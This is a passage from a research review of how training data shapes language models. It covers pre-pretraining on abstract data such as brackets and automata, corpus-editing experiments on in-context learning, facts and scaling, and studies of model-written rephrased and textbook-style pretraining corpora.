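None of the abstract sources reliably improved scores on language benchmarks, including tests of syntax. The most promising source, the 16-state automata, had an estimated effect of 0.4 points without fine-tuning, and the 95% interval included zero. English Wikipedia raised the same scores by 1.2 points.

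### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues argued that brackets give a model a grammatical prior, a bias towards nested structure that makes grammar easier to learn. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They also used a retrieval test in which a list of nouns appears twice in a passage. A model that can find the first list should predict the second one well.

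Yamaguchi and colleagues ran both tests in their 12 combinations of model size and human text. They called a gain stable if its average over the second half of training was larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints. Bracket training improved retrieval in all 12 settings, and the gain was stable in seven. It improved grammatical judgement in nine, but the gain was stable in only one. Average benchmark scores rose stably in 10. They conclude that the models carry over long-range retrieval rather than grammar.

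Their comparison of abstract tasks is also evidence against the idea that models carry over grammar. Training on automata, which contain no nested brackets, raised benchmark scores almost as much as training on brackets did. Another bracket language, with markers that show exactly which brackets match, did slightly worse than plain brackets.

BLiMP scores fluctuate a lot, so the lack of stable gains is only weak evidence that grammar didn't improve. In one long run, the bracket model went from 3.1 points ahead of the baseline at 42 billion tokens to 15.5 points behind at 100 billion. Jiang and colleagues did find that BLiMP scores rose, from 71.5% to 72.9% with 350 million parameters and from 73.2% to 75.5% with 1.3 billion. But their abstract task was merging two lists and dropping duplicates, which involves nothing like a sentence. A model can apparently get better at judging grammar without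 training on anything like grammar, so even a clear gain on BLiMP wouldn't show that the model learned grammar from brackets.

The case for retrieval has gaps too. The retrieval score is the average loss over the whole passage, not only the second list, so a model that was simply better at predicting English would also improve. And the size of the retrieval gain is a poor guide to the size of the benchmark gain. Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the human text for their 3-billion-parameter models, starting from the mostly-web mixture Marin:

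| Human text | Benchmark gain (points) | BLiMP gain (points) | Fall in retrieval loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.073 |
| Marin with 17% mathematics | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.024 |
| Marin's web pages only | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.054 |
| Educational web pages only | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.042 |
| Marin without web pages | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

Adding mathematics cut the improvement in retrieval by two-thirds and left the benchmark gain unchanged. On the OLMo 3 mixture, retrieval loss fell by 0.056 but benchmark scores didn't rise.

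The last row fits the retrieval explanation better, because both gains nearly vanish. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't explain why web text matters so much. One possibility is that most of the benchmarks use ordinary prose, and a model trained only on code and mathematics may understand such prose too poorly for better retrieval to help.

### The duplicate-removal task

Yamaguchi and colleagues also base their argument on the duplicate-removal task, which lowered the benchmark score by 7.2 points and raised the retrieval loss by 0.587 nats. They argue that the task requires only a record of which tokens have appeared, whereas brackets and automata require the model to find a specific earlier position.

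That description of the task is doubtful because the output has to keep the original order. Given 5 3 5 8, the model must print 5 3 8. After printing 3, it has to find the 3 in the input and move on to the next value it hasn't printed. A record of the tokens seen so far isn't enough to determine which value comes next. The transplant experiments also show that this task can teach retrieval, since attention layers trained on it raised accuracy on the marker task from 11.3% to 88.9%.

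It was also among the best tasks for text in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, who used it very differently:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an example | Input of 8 to 64 tokens | 2,048 numbers in total |
| Amount of abstract data | Up to about 20 million tokens | 1.05 billion tokens |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | The answer only | All, by their definition |
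| Embeddings after the first phase | New | Carried over |

If the input numbers are uniformly random, about 64% of each long example is an unpredictable list, so a model that trains on every token trains mostly on noise. Too much training may also have done harm. Jiang and colleagues found that this task transferred best when the model had learned it moderately well, and that further improvement on it worsened later results on web text. A fairer test of the retrieval explanation would keep the length, loss and amount of data the same and change only whether the task requires finding an earlier position.

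### Matching the data to the target

Lee and colleagues propose that abstract data should be about as complex as the text that follows it in training. Web text benefited most from the least compressible automata, and code from more compressible ones. The code is also more compressible than the web text, since gzip reduces it to 32% of its original size and the web text to 60–70%.

The evidence for this rule is thin. It rests on two kinds of target and four bands of complexity, and the top band has no upper limit, so the test can't show whether automata more complex than web text would do worse. The two-colour automata are evidence against it, because they produce the simplest data but their gains lasted longest as the amount of data grew. Gzip also doesn't separate useful complexity from noise, which may be why the 256-state automata of Veitsman and colleagues did worse than the 16-state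 ones.

Combining tasks may work better than looking for a single ideal one. Jiang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of duplicate removal and list merging, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Models trained on several of these mixtures did better on Wikipedia text and Java code than models trained on either task alone.

### What happens to the skill during language training

Stern and colleagues tracked how well models predicted abstract data after training switched to human text. Most studies can't measure this because they replace the model's vocabulary between the two phases. Stern and colleagues used a single vocabulary that covered brackets, automata and text, and they used 5% of the training compute on the abstract data.

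The models learned the abstract data, but their loss on it began to rise as soon as the human text started. The same happened with computer code. When the researchers instead made abstract data 5% of every training batch, the models kept improving on it. This also lowered the loss on web text slightly, though not significantly in every case, and the researchers hadn't tuned these runs.

They take the forgetting as a sign that the model doesn't fully keep the prior it learned in the first phase. But loss on abstract data depends on more than the underlying skill. Suppose a model can still match brackets perfectly, but after months of training on prose, where brackets are rare, it gives all bracket tokens together a probability of 1/1,024. That alone adds 10 bits to the loss on every bracket, even if the model assigns all of that probability to the correct one.

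Stern and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer it with the result for code. Most tokens in code also appear in ordinary text, so the model keeps predicting them, yet its loss on code still rises. The answer is reasonable, but code also contains a lot of contingent information, such as function names and the conventions of a programming language. A model could forget those and still track nested structure well.

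Lee and colleagues found another reason for caution when they trained a model on web text alone and measured its loss on automata. The loss fell at first and later rose. Specialising in text can therefore make a model worse at abstract data even when it has no earlier training on that data to forget.

Some evidence also suggests that the first phase has lasting effects. After language training, the automata-trained model of Lee and colleagues attended to nearby tokens in its early layers and distant ones in its later layers, while the baseline did the opposite. The retrieval test of Yamaguchi and colleagues uses English nouns, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar tokens. On Marin, the bracket model still led on this test after 100 billion tokens of human text. On pure web text, its lead on the test had disappeared by then, though its benchmark scores were still 1.6 points higher.

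A relearning test could help settle the question. After language training, researchers could train both models on abstract data and see whether the one that had trained on it before learns faster. If it does, some of the original structure has survived, even if that model's loss on abstract data had risen to the baseline's level.

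## Experiments that build or edit a corpus to find what causes an ability

Pre-pretraining experiments compare kinds of data, such as brackets and automata, that differ in many ways. To find out which feature of a corpus produces an ability, researchers try to change one feature and keep the rest the same. They either build an artificial corpus with an adjustable property and test whether the ability appears, or remove a property from real text and test whether it disappears.

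An artificial corpus can show that a property of the training data is enough to produce an ability. But web text has many properties that might produce the same ability, so that property may contribute little in models trained on web text. Removing a property from real text is a stronger test of what these models depend on, although it is difficult to remove one property without changing others.

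### Clustered and rare items

Words in real text tend to come in clusters. A rare surname might appear ten times in one article and never in the next thousand. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this clustering, or burstiness, could explain in-context learning. It used images of handwritten characters instead of text to control exactly how often each one appeared.

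Each training sequence had eight labelled characters followed by one for the model to label. A character's label never changed during training, so the model could either memorise it or copy it from an earlier example in the sequence. In bursty sequences, the final character appeared three times among the eight examples. The researchers then tested in-context learning with new characters and randomly assigned labels, and memory with characters from training that were missing from the examples.

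A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memory. With the share fixed at 90%, in-context learning improved further when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and flipped images raised it to 12,800. Recurrent networks of the same size failed to learn in context from the same data.

Language models can both learn from examples in the prompt and recall what they memorised in training, so Chan and colleagues looked for training data that would allow both. They found that both abilities were strong when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly how words are distributed in natural language (Zipf's law). Even then, the models memorised only the common characters and did no better than chance at recalling the rare ones.

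Later work supports the role of repetition more clearly than the role of the long tail. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. They generated sequences from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled how often an earlier token reappeared and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed when earlier tokens reappeared at 10% of positions and were followed by the same token 90% of the time. They did not form when the two percentages were swapped, even though the data contained just as many complete repeats.

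In another experiment with fully synthetic data, a Zipf distribution made a difference only when repetition was barely frequent and reliable enough for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues also filtered real web text and found that induction heads didn't form when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found that heavy-tailed training data helped models identify the right task when test conditions changed, but made generalisation worse, especially when data was scarce.

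### The number of different tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks in the training data. Each task was a hidden set of eight coefficients. Each prompt contained up to 16 pairs of inputs and noisy outputs, and the model had to predict the output for each input from the pairs before it.

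An example with one coefficient shows the difference between memorising the training tasks and learning a general method. Suppose every training task multiplies its input by either 1 or 3, and a new task multiplies by 5. The prompt gives the examples 1 → 5 and 2 → 10, then asks about 3. A model that has memorised the training tasks will use the closer training multiplier, 3, and answer 9. A model that has learned a general method for fitting a line will answer about 14.3, slightly below 15 because the method allows for noise.

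With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards the general method. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training examples per task brought the models closer to the memorising predictor below this threshold and closer to the general method above it. Larger models needed more tasks to cross the threshold, while a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it.

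This result complicates the idea that in-context learning works by averaging over the sources in the training data. A perfect average over a finite list of tasks would fail on tasks outside the list. The transformers solved new tasks because they did not fully minimise their training loss. The result is also a reason to use many generators for abstract data, as Guo and colleagues also found.

Two papers develop the theory. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that diversity can also speed up training, because a model first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences more quickly. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies a simplified setting where documents come from a mixture of topics. If there are enough topics, the general solution appears first but eventually gives way to a specialised one, and it lasts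 longer when there are more topics. Chan and colleagues also saw some models lose in-context learning as training continued, so an ability that generated data produces early in training may not last.

### Removing patterns from real text

Ordinary web pages contain few lists of solved examples like those in these artificial tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that pairs of similar phrases play the same role. In one of their examples, a medical text contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases end with a year, so the earlier one helps a model predict the end of the later one.

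To find such pairs, they gave GPT-2 one training update on the earlier phrase and measured how much this improved its prediction of the last token in the later phrase. They replaced that token with a random one in the highest-scoring pairs, then continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. The models had between 117 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, and compared them with models that continued training on unaltered text:

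| Tokens replaced | Average fall in in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context, excluding parallel phrases | 17.5% |
| Ends of parallel phrases, excluding repeated word pairs | 37.9% |
| Ends of all parallel phrases | 51.1% |

After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the models did about as well as those trained with random replacements. They could still learn the tasks, but they had become worse at inferring them from a prompt.

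The experiment leaves some doubt about where the ability originally came from, because GPT-2 had already learned it before the altered training began. Replacing predictable tokens with noise teaches a model that patterns in its context are unreliable. The result for distant context suggests this effect accounts for some of the damage, but probably not most of it.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, avoided both problems. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the Pile and left the text unchanged. They excluded from the loss any token that completed a word pair already seen in the passage, so the model got no direct reward for copying it. These made up 31.7% of tokens.

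The change greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the altered model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a control that excluded the same number of tokens at random.

The researchers then tested 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". At the end of training, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never contained the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. These scores are low and come from one main run of each kind, but a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

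Training on abstract data such as cellular automata produces many induction heads, but Şahin and colleagues show that other kinds of in-context learning can develop with fewer and weaker ones. An abstract corpus that teaches copying may therefore contribute little to tasks like the one about capitals, which also require facts from human text.

### Facts about invented people

A model can answer a factual question correctly because its training data contained a similar question, so it is hard to tell how the model learned the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people. A program gave each person a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. It then wrote a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

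The researchers trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports that the models answered 9.7% of questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on five versions with different wording and shuffled sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li found that larger models and longer training didn't fix the failure with single biographies, even though the models could recite the text.

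They examined the models' internal activations to find out why. A model trained on varied biographies stored nearly all of a person's details with the name, while a model trained on a single biography per person spread them over the other words. If a birthplace always follows the same sentence about a birth date, the model can use that whole sentence as its cue, which is missing from a question that contains only the name. In shuffled and reworded biographies, the name is the only cue that works every time.

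Shuffling sentences adds no facts, so by Shannon's measure the extra biographies contain no new information about these people. But they still help a model use the facts, which clearly shows that computation can increase what a limited learner gets from its data. This is one reason developers have models rewrite real documents.

The failure also occurs in larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li note that another team confirmed it in Llama-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and that their own follow-up with 20 million invented people gave similar results. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies to study recall, because none of the facts can be worked out from the others.

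Models probably have less trouble learning from real web text than from the single biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some people several varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the people with one. A web corpus describes many famous people in many ways, which may help a model store facts about obscure people. Training on biographies and questions together also worked, reaching 86.6% accuracy with one biography per person.

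### Code and mathematical reasoning

Programs have precise, nested structure, and developers often credit training on them with improving reasoning in general. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that found such a benefit. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, suspected that those studies had not separated code from the prose explanations that appear with it in web pages and tutorials. Some researchers had even counted web markup as code.

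Zhao and colleagues divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven parts. One contained only programs, with the comments removed, and another contained code alongside explanations. They trained one model on the full corpus. For a second model, they removed the comment-free programs and replaced them with more data from the other six parts.

Pure code made the model much better at programming but lowered its mathematics scores by 14% on average. The researchers then tried to find a kind of structure that did help. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from other text and used it to pick out the most code-like mathematical documents, which tended to have indented steps and many symbols. These replaced some of the ordinary mathematics:

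| Test | Effect of including pure code | Effect of using more structured mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath | −3% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |

These results are evidence against the idea that any highly structured data improves reasoning. However, the model trained without pure code also saw more mathematics. If code made up 20% of the corpus, removing it would increase every other part by 25%. Some of the apparent harm from code may come from displacing that text, as in the compute-matched tests of abstract data. To separate the two effects, researchers could replace the code with text unrelated to mathematics.

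The second comparison keeps the amount of mathematics fixed, so it doesn't have this problem. But the selected documents were also much longer than ordinary ones in a reference collection (2,821 against 531 on the paper's measure of length) and had more steps. The benefit could come from the length of the worked solutions as much as from their structure.

Other evidence is more favourable to code. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) removed one dataset at a time from a small model's training mixture and found that code helped with mathematics more than mathematics helped with code. That study measured prediction loss rather than test scores, and its code may have included more explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that mathematics raised scores on Codeforces contest problems by 37% but lowered them by 17% on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code.

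### Where scaling exponents come from

Researchers have also built corpora to study scaling itself. Barkeshli and colleagues started from their random walks and made the data gradually more like language. Their next step was to generate sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities taken from web text. After that they used text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and finally web text. In each case they measured how quickly the loss of a small transformer fell as model size or data increased:

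| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The exponent for model size fell by about half as the data became more realistic, while the exponent for data hardly changed after the random walks. A corpus that contains only word-pair statistics therefore has almost the same data exponent as real language. This further weakens Cowsik and colleagues' argument that similar exponents for self-play and human text point to shared structure.

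Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to calculate the data exponent from the text itself. Their idea is that more data lets a model use words from further back. The derivation has four steps:

1. Tokens that are close together are more strongly related than distant ones. Suppose the strength of the relationship at a distance of n tokens falls as n^−c.
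2. A corpus of D tokens gives only a noisy estimate of that strength, with an error proportional to D^−1/2. The model can detect a relationship only while n^−c is larger than the error, so the greatest useful distance grows as D^(1/2c).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. Suppose that with n tokens of context, the loss of an ideal predictor exceeds its final level by an amount proportional to n^−h.
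4. Putting the greatest useful distance into this expression gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−h/2c). The data exponent is h/2c.

The last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use a relationship once there is enough data to detect it. The loss then depends mainly on how much of the preceding text the model can use.

For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and colleagues measured c = 0.88 and h = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. Doubling the data should then extend the useful context by 48% and remove 12% of the excess loss. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When they trained transformers on different amounts of each corpus, the loss fell at close to the predicted rates.

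The result is impressive, but the prediction uses trained models as well as raw text. The value of c comes from counting pairs of tokens, whereas h comes from the models' losses. Several other kinds of model gave similar values of h, which makes h more likely to be a property of the text. The test also covers useful contexts of only a few dozen tokens, far shorter than those of current models.

The predicted exponents are well below the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found and the 0.5 that Barkeshli and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that Cagnetta and colleagues don't subtract the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited data and context, when they rescale their loss curves. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out this constant can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The theory may therefore predict the slope over the range tested but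 not the exponent that would hold for much larger corpora.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling differently, starting from the skewed frequencies of words (Zipf's law). This skew makes the vocabulary of a corpus grow as a power law, and the paper argues that the information left to learn grows in a similar way. Random walks produce smooth scaling without this skew, so Zipf's law can't be necessary for scaling in general, but it could still set the exponent for human text.

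An edited corpus could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could cut real text into ten-word pieces and shuffle them across the corpus, which would leave word frequencies unchanged but destroy relationships between words farther apart. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the benefit of more data should shrink sharply once a model can use about ten words of context. If word frequencies set the exponent, the loss should keep falling at about the same rate.

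## Experiments that replace human text with model-written text

In experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models use facts much better after training on several wordings of them. With real corpora, researchers usually have a language model reword the text or write new documents. Unlike brackets or cellular automata, such text can contain facts about the world, so it could in principle replace the human corpus rather than just prepare a model to train on it. However, the generator itself learned from human text, which makes a good result harder to interpret.

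### Two recipes

Suppose a shop's web page contains this text:

"Home > Bikes > Folding. Alder 16 NOW £545 (was £640)!! 11.2 kg, folds in 15 secs."

A model that rephrases the page in an encyclopedic style might write:

"The Alder 16 is a folding bicycle that weighs 11.2 kg and folds in 15 seconds. Its price has fallen from £640 to £545."

A textbook chapter based on the same page could be quite different:

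"Many folding bicycles have a hinge in the main tube. Their small wheels save space but travel less far per turn, so the bicycles need higher gears. Exercise: a wheel with a circumference of 1.3 m turns 200 times. How far does the bicycle travel? Answer: 260 m."

The shop's page doesn't mention hinges or gears, so the generator must have learned about them in its own training.

Kang and colleagues used both recipes. They say their textbooks start from keywords, but they prompt the generator with the text of a web page and have it outline a ten-chapter textbook. The generator then writes each chapter from the outline alone. One odd result was an outline for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, generated from a page of baseball news. Rephrasing can also go wrong, as in a sample about a car part where the generator wrote a question about the cooling area of the standard unit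 and gave the answer as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

### From TinyStories to phi-4

An early success was TinyStories (2023), the collection of GPT-written children's stories that Cagnetta and colleagues later used to study scaling. According to *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), models with 1 to 10 million parameters trained on these stories learned to write several paragraphs of coherent, grammatical text. That was striking for such small models, although stories for young children cover a tiny part of what people write about.

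Microsoft's phi models extended the approach to general knowledge and reasoning. Phi-1.5 (2023), with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained mainly on synthetic textbooks and matched the benchmark scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia (2024) was an open attempt to reproduce the method. It contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral 8x7B, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI.

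Later phi models brought back curated web text. According to Kang and colleagues, phi-4's developers argued that synthetic data is especially good for reasoning when the training budget is large and more web text adds little. The developers also acknowledged that it can weaken a model's grounding in facts and make it more likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently. We would expect this if textbooks explain general ideas well but contain fewer particular facts than the web.

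### Web text, rephrased text and textbooks

Kang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the two recipes. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered web pages, and Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the synthetic text. They measured average loss on 15 collections of English, including medical abstracts, court opinions, film subtitles and novels. For models with 1 billion parameters, the results were:

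| Training data | Loss compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No better |
| One-third or two-thirds rephrased text, the rest web text | Clearly lower |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Higher |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Lower after about 20 billion tokens |

At larger data budgets, the mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 40 billion to 200 billion tokens of web text lowers perplexity by about 12%. A mixture that matches 200 billion tokens of web text with only 40 billion therefore has about 12% lower perplexity than web text at 40 billion tokens. This is about twice the advantage Lee and colleagues usually found with cellular automata.

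The speed-up excludes the compute used to generate the text, which matters in a compute-matched comparison. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to write one token, plus those needed to read the source page. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 6 billion. If a third of the tokens are synthetic and the developer uses them only once, a fivefold speed-up shrinks to less than threefold. The extra compute matters less when developers reuse the text or train larger models on it.

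In another 400 or so runs, Kang and colleagues looked for the best share of synthetic text in the training data. For encyclopedic rephrasing, it was about 30% across model sizes and budgets. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and budgets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because they tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

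They also used their fitted curves to predict results at larger scales. The curves had predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens to within about 0.4%, but some of the longer extrapolations look doubtful. For example, the fitted value of E (the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size) was lower for textbooks alone than for web text alone, although the textbook models did clearly worse in the actual runs.

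### Whether the textbook results show model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety that can occur when each model in a series trains on the previous model's output. Some theoretical work predicts harm after a single round, even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. Kang and colleagues tested a single round. Their results for rephrased text clearly contradict that prediction, but they consider their results for textbook-style text largely consistent with it.

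The textbook evidence is weaker than has been suggested. A theory that predicts harm from any amount of synthetic data can't explain why replacing a third of the web text with model-written textbooks eventually lowered the loss. Textbooks also differ from web text in genre. A model trained only on textbooks will probably be bad at predicting film subtitles, whether people or models wrote them. The study didn't include a control group trained on human-written textbooks, which would help separate the effects of genre from those of machine generation.

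Kang and colleagues checked for a loss of variety by counting individual words and word fragments. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text, and the web text was closest to the test collections. But models trained on web text alone did worse than those trained on the best mixtures, so this kind of similarity is a poor predictor of how useful a corpus is for training.

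### The choice of format

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rephrasing in more detail. Their standard learner had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased and half original web text. Both halves came from the pages of FineWeb, a large web corpus, that a classifier had rated highest for educational quality. They averaged scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The generator for these tests was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters:

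| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original high-quality pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, another filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| Half summaries | 13.01 |
| Half Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Half tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Half mathematics problems with solutions | 15.31 |

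All the rephrased versions beat the original pages, but only the more structured formats clearly beat DCLM. The source pages and generator stayed the same, so the wide range of scores is good evidence that format matters.

Part of the advantage may be specific to the benchmarks. On SQuAD v2, where a model answers questions about a passage, the mathematics format scored 11.25 points higher than DCLM, which accounts for about 60% of the format's lead in the overall average. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which are closer to ordinary prose and everyday common sense, DCLM did better than all four new formats (mathematics, tables, tutorials and frequently asked questions). Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that resembles the benchmarks for data that is better in general.

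### How much original text to keep

Removing the original web text lowered the score for each of the four new formats. The loss was 0.1 points for mathematics problems and 2.0 points for tutorials. The loss was most consistent on HellaSwag and PIQA, so the original text seems to supply ordinary language that the rewritten versions lack.

Niklaus and colleagues then varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, using a different generator, SmolLM2. The average score rose from 15.1 at 10% to 16.8 at 60%, and stayed almost level up to 90%. A developer following this study would use about twice as much synthetic text as Kang and colleagues recommend.

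The two studies use different measures, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A model must train on many kinds of prose to reach a low average loss on novels, subtitles and court opinions, but its benchmark scores can improve a lot when the training text contains many questions with short answers. The studies also used different formats, generators and web pages, so neither percentage is likely to hold generally.

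The quality of the pages being rephrased mattered less when the original half of the mixture was good. Niklaus and colleagues rephrased low-rated pages as tutorials and mixed them with high-rated originals. This mixture scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for high-rated pages alone. Mixing the same tutorials with low-rated originals scored only 9.63, compared with 8.83 for low-rated pages alone. They conclude that rephrasing can turn poor web pages into useful training data. But they didn't test an equal mixture of high-rated and unaltered low-rated pages, so some of the gain over high-rated pages alone could come from greater variety.

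### The size and type of generator

If a learner mainly absorbs its generator's knowledge, a larger generator should produce better data. Three studies found that the benefit of size soon levels off:

| Study | Where the benefit levelled off | Larger generators |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion was no better, and worse for encyclopedic rephrasing |
| *BeyondWeb* | 3 billion | 8 billion was only slightly better |
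| Niklaus and colleagues | About 1 billion | 4, 12 and 27 billion gave no consistent gain |

Niklaus and colleagues tested the widest range of generator sizes, from 135 million to 27 billion parameters. With the mathematics format, the average score rose from 13.80 to 15.31 when the Gemma generator grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, then fell to 14.76 at 27 billion. The pattern was similar for learners with 6.2 billion parameters. One exception was a complicated prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting, which worked best when the generator had 4 billion parameters. Small differences in these results mean little, because changing only the random seed can shift the average by a few tenths of a point.

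All of these tests used rephrasing. Generator size could matter more for model-written textbooks, because the generator supplies the facts, but none of the three studies isolated that effect.

Once generators had about 1 billion parameters, their family made a bigger difference than any further increase in size. Niklaus and colleagues compared six models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, averaging the learner's scores over the four new formats. They also examined 10,000 mathematics outputs from each generator:

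| Generator | Distinct openings | Correct equations | Average learner score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 57.3% | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 71.1% | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 61.8% | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 71.6% | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 68.1% | 14.72 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 78.9% | 14.49 |

SmolLM2 produced the best training data even though it followed the instructions badly. Almost a quarter of its supposed mathematics problems contained no digits, and one asked who the architect Paul Revere Williams was. Qwen 3 followed the format almost perfectly, but its data ranked last. More than three-quarters of its outputs began with the word "Problem". Niklaus and colleagues attribute the result to "template collapse", in which a generator repeats the same phrasing so often that a model trained on its output gains little from each new example.

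The rest of the table doesn't fit that explanation well. Gemma 3 had nearly as many distinct openings as SmolLM2 but scored almost two points lower, while Falcon 3 came second with far fewer. Openings are a crude measure of variety, and a broader measure in the study correlated only weakly with performance. Niklaus and colleagues also suggest that SmolLM2 may have done well because its developers had trained it specifically to rewrite text.

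Niklaus and colleagues' best recipe mixed tables written by SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) with original high-quality web pages, and scored 17.18, 3.4 points more than DCLM. In a separate set of 72 runs with different random seeds, learners with 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters gained 4.7 to 5.2 points when tables replaced half of the high-quality pages. The group used the four formats to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. Generating it took about 14,700 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of the time needed for an earlier dataset of similar size that used a 70-billion-parameter generator.

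### SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus

The AI company Pleias has gone further and trained models with no web text at all. Its release post, *SYNTH* (2025), introduced a corpus based on about 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteer editors had chosen as essential. In *It's All Training* (2026), Pleias researchers and academic colleagues describe a version based on 58,698 articles, with almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages. Most of it is questions and answers, which they produce in four steps:

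1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes examples of questions, reasoning and answers. The researchers use these to fine-tune smaller models, mostly based on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.
2. One of the smaller models writes questions about a section of an article. A random process sets conditions such as the language, the difficulty and the expertise of the person asking. For a fifth of the questions, the right response is to refuse, correct a mistake or express uncertainty.
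3. A search system finds a related paragraph in another article.
4. A second small model receives the question and both passages. It writes out a line of reasoning and an answer, as if it had to work the answer out without seeing the passages.

The process expands each section about a hundredfold. Other parts of the SYNTH corpus contain arithmetic, editing, creative writing and multiple-choice questions. Models trained on SYNTH can follow instructions straight after pretraining because the corpus consists of instructions and responses.

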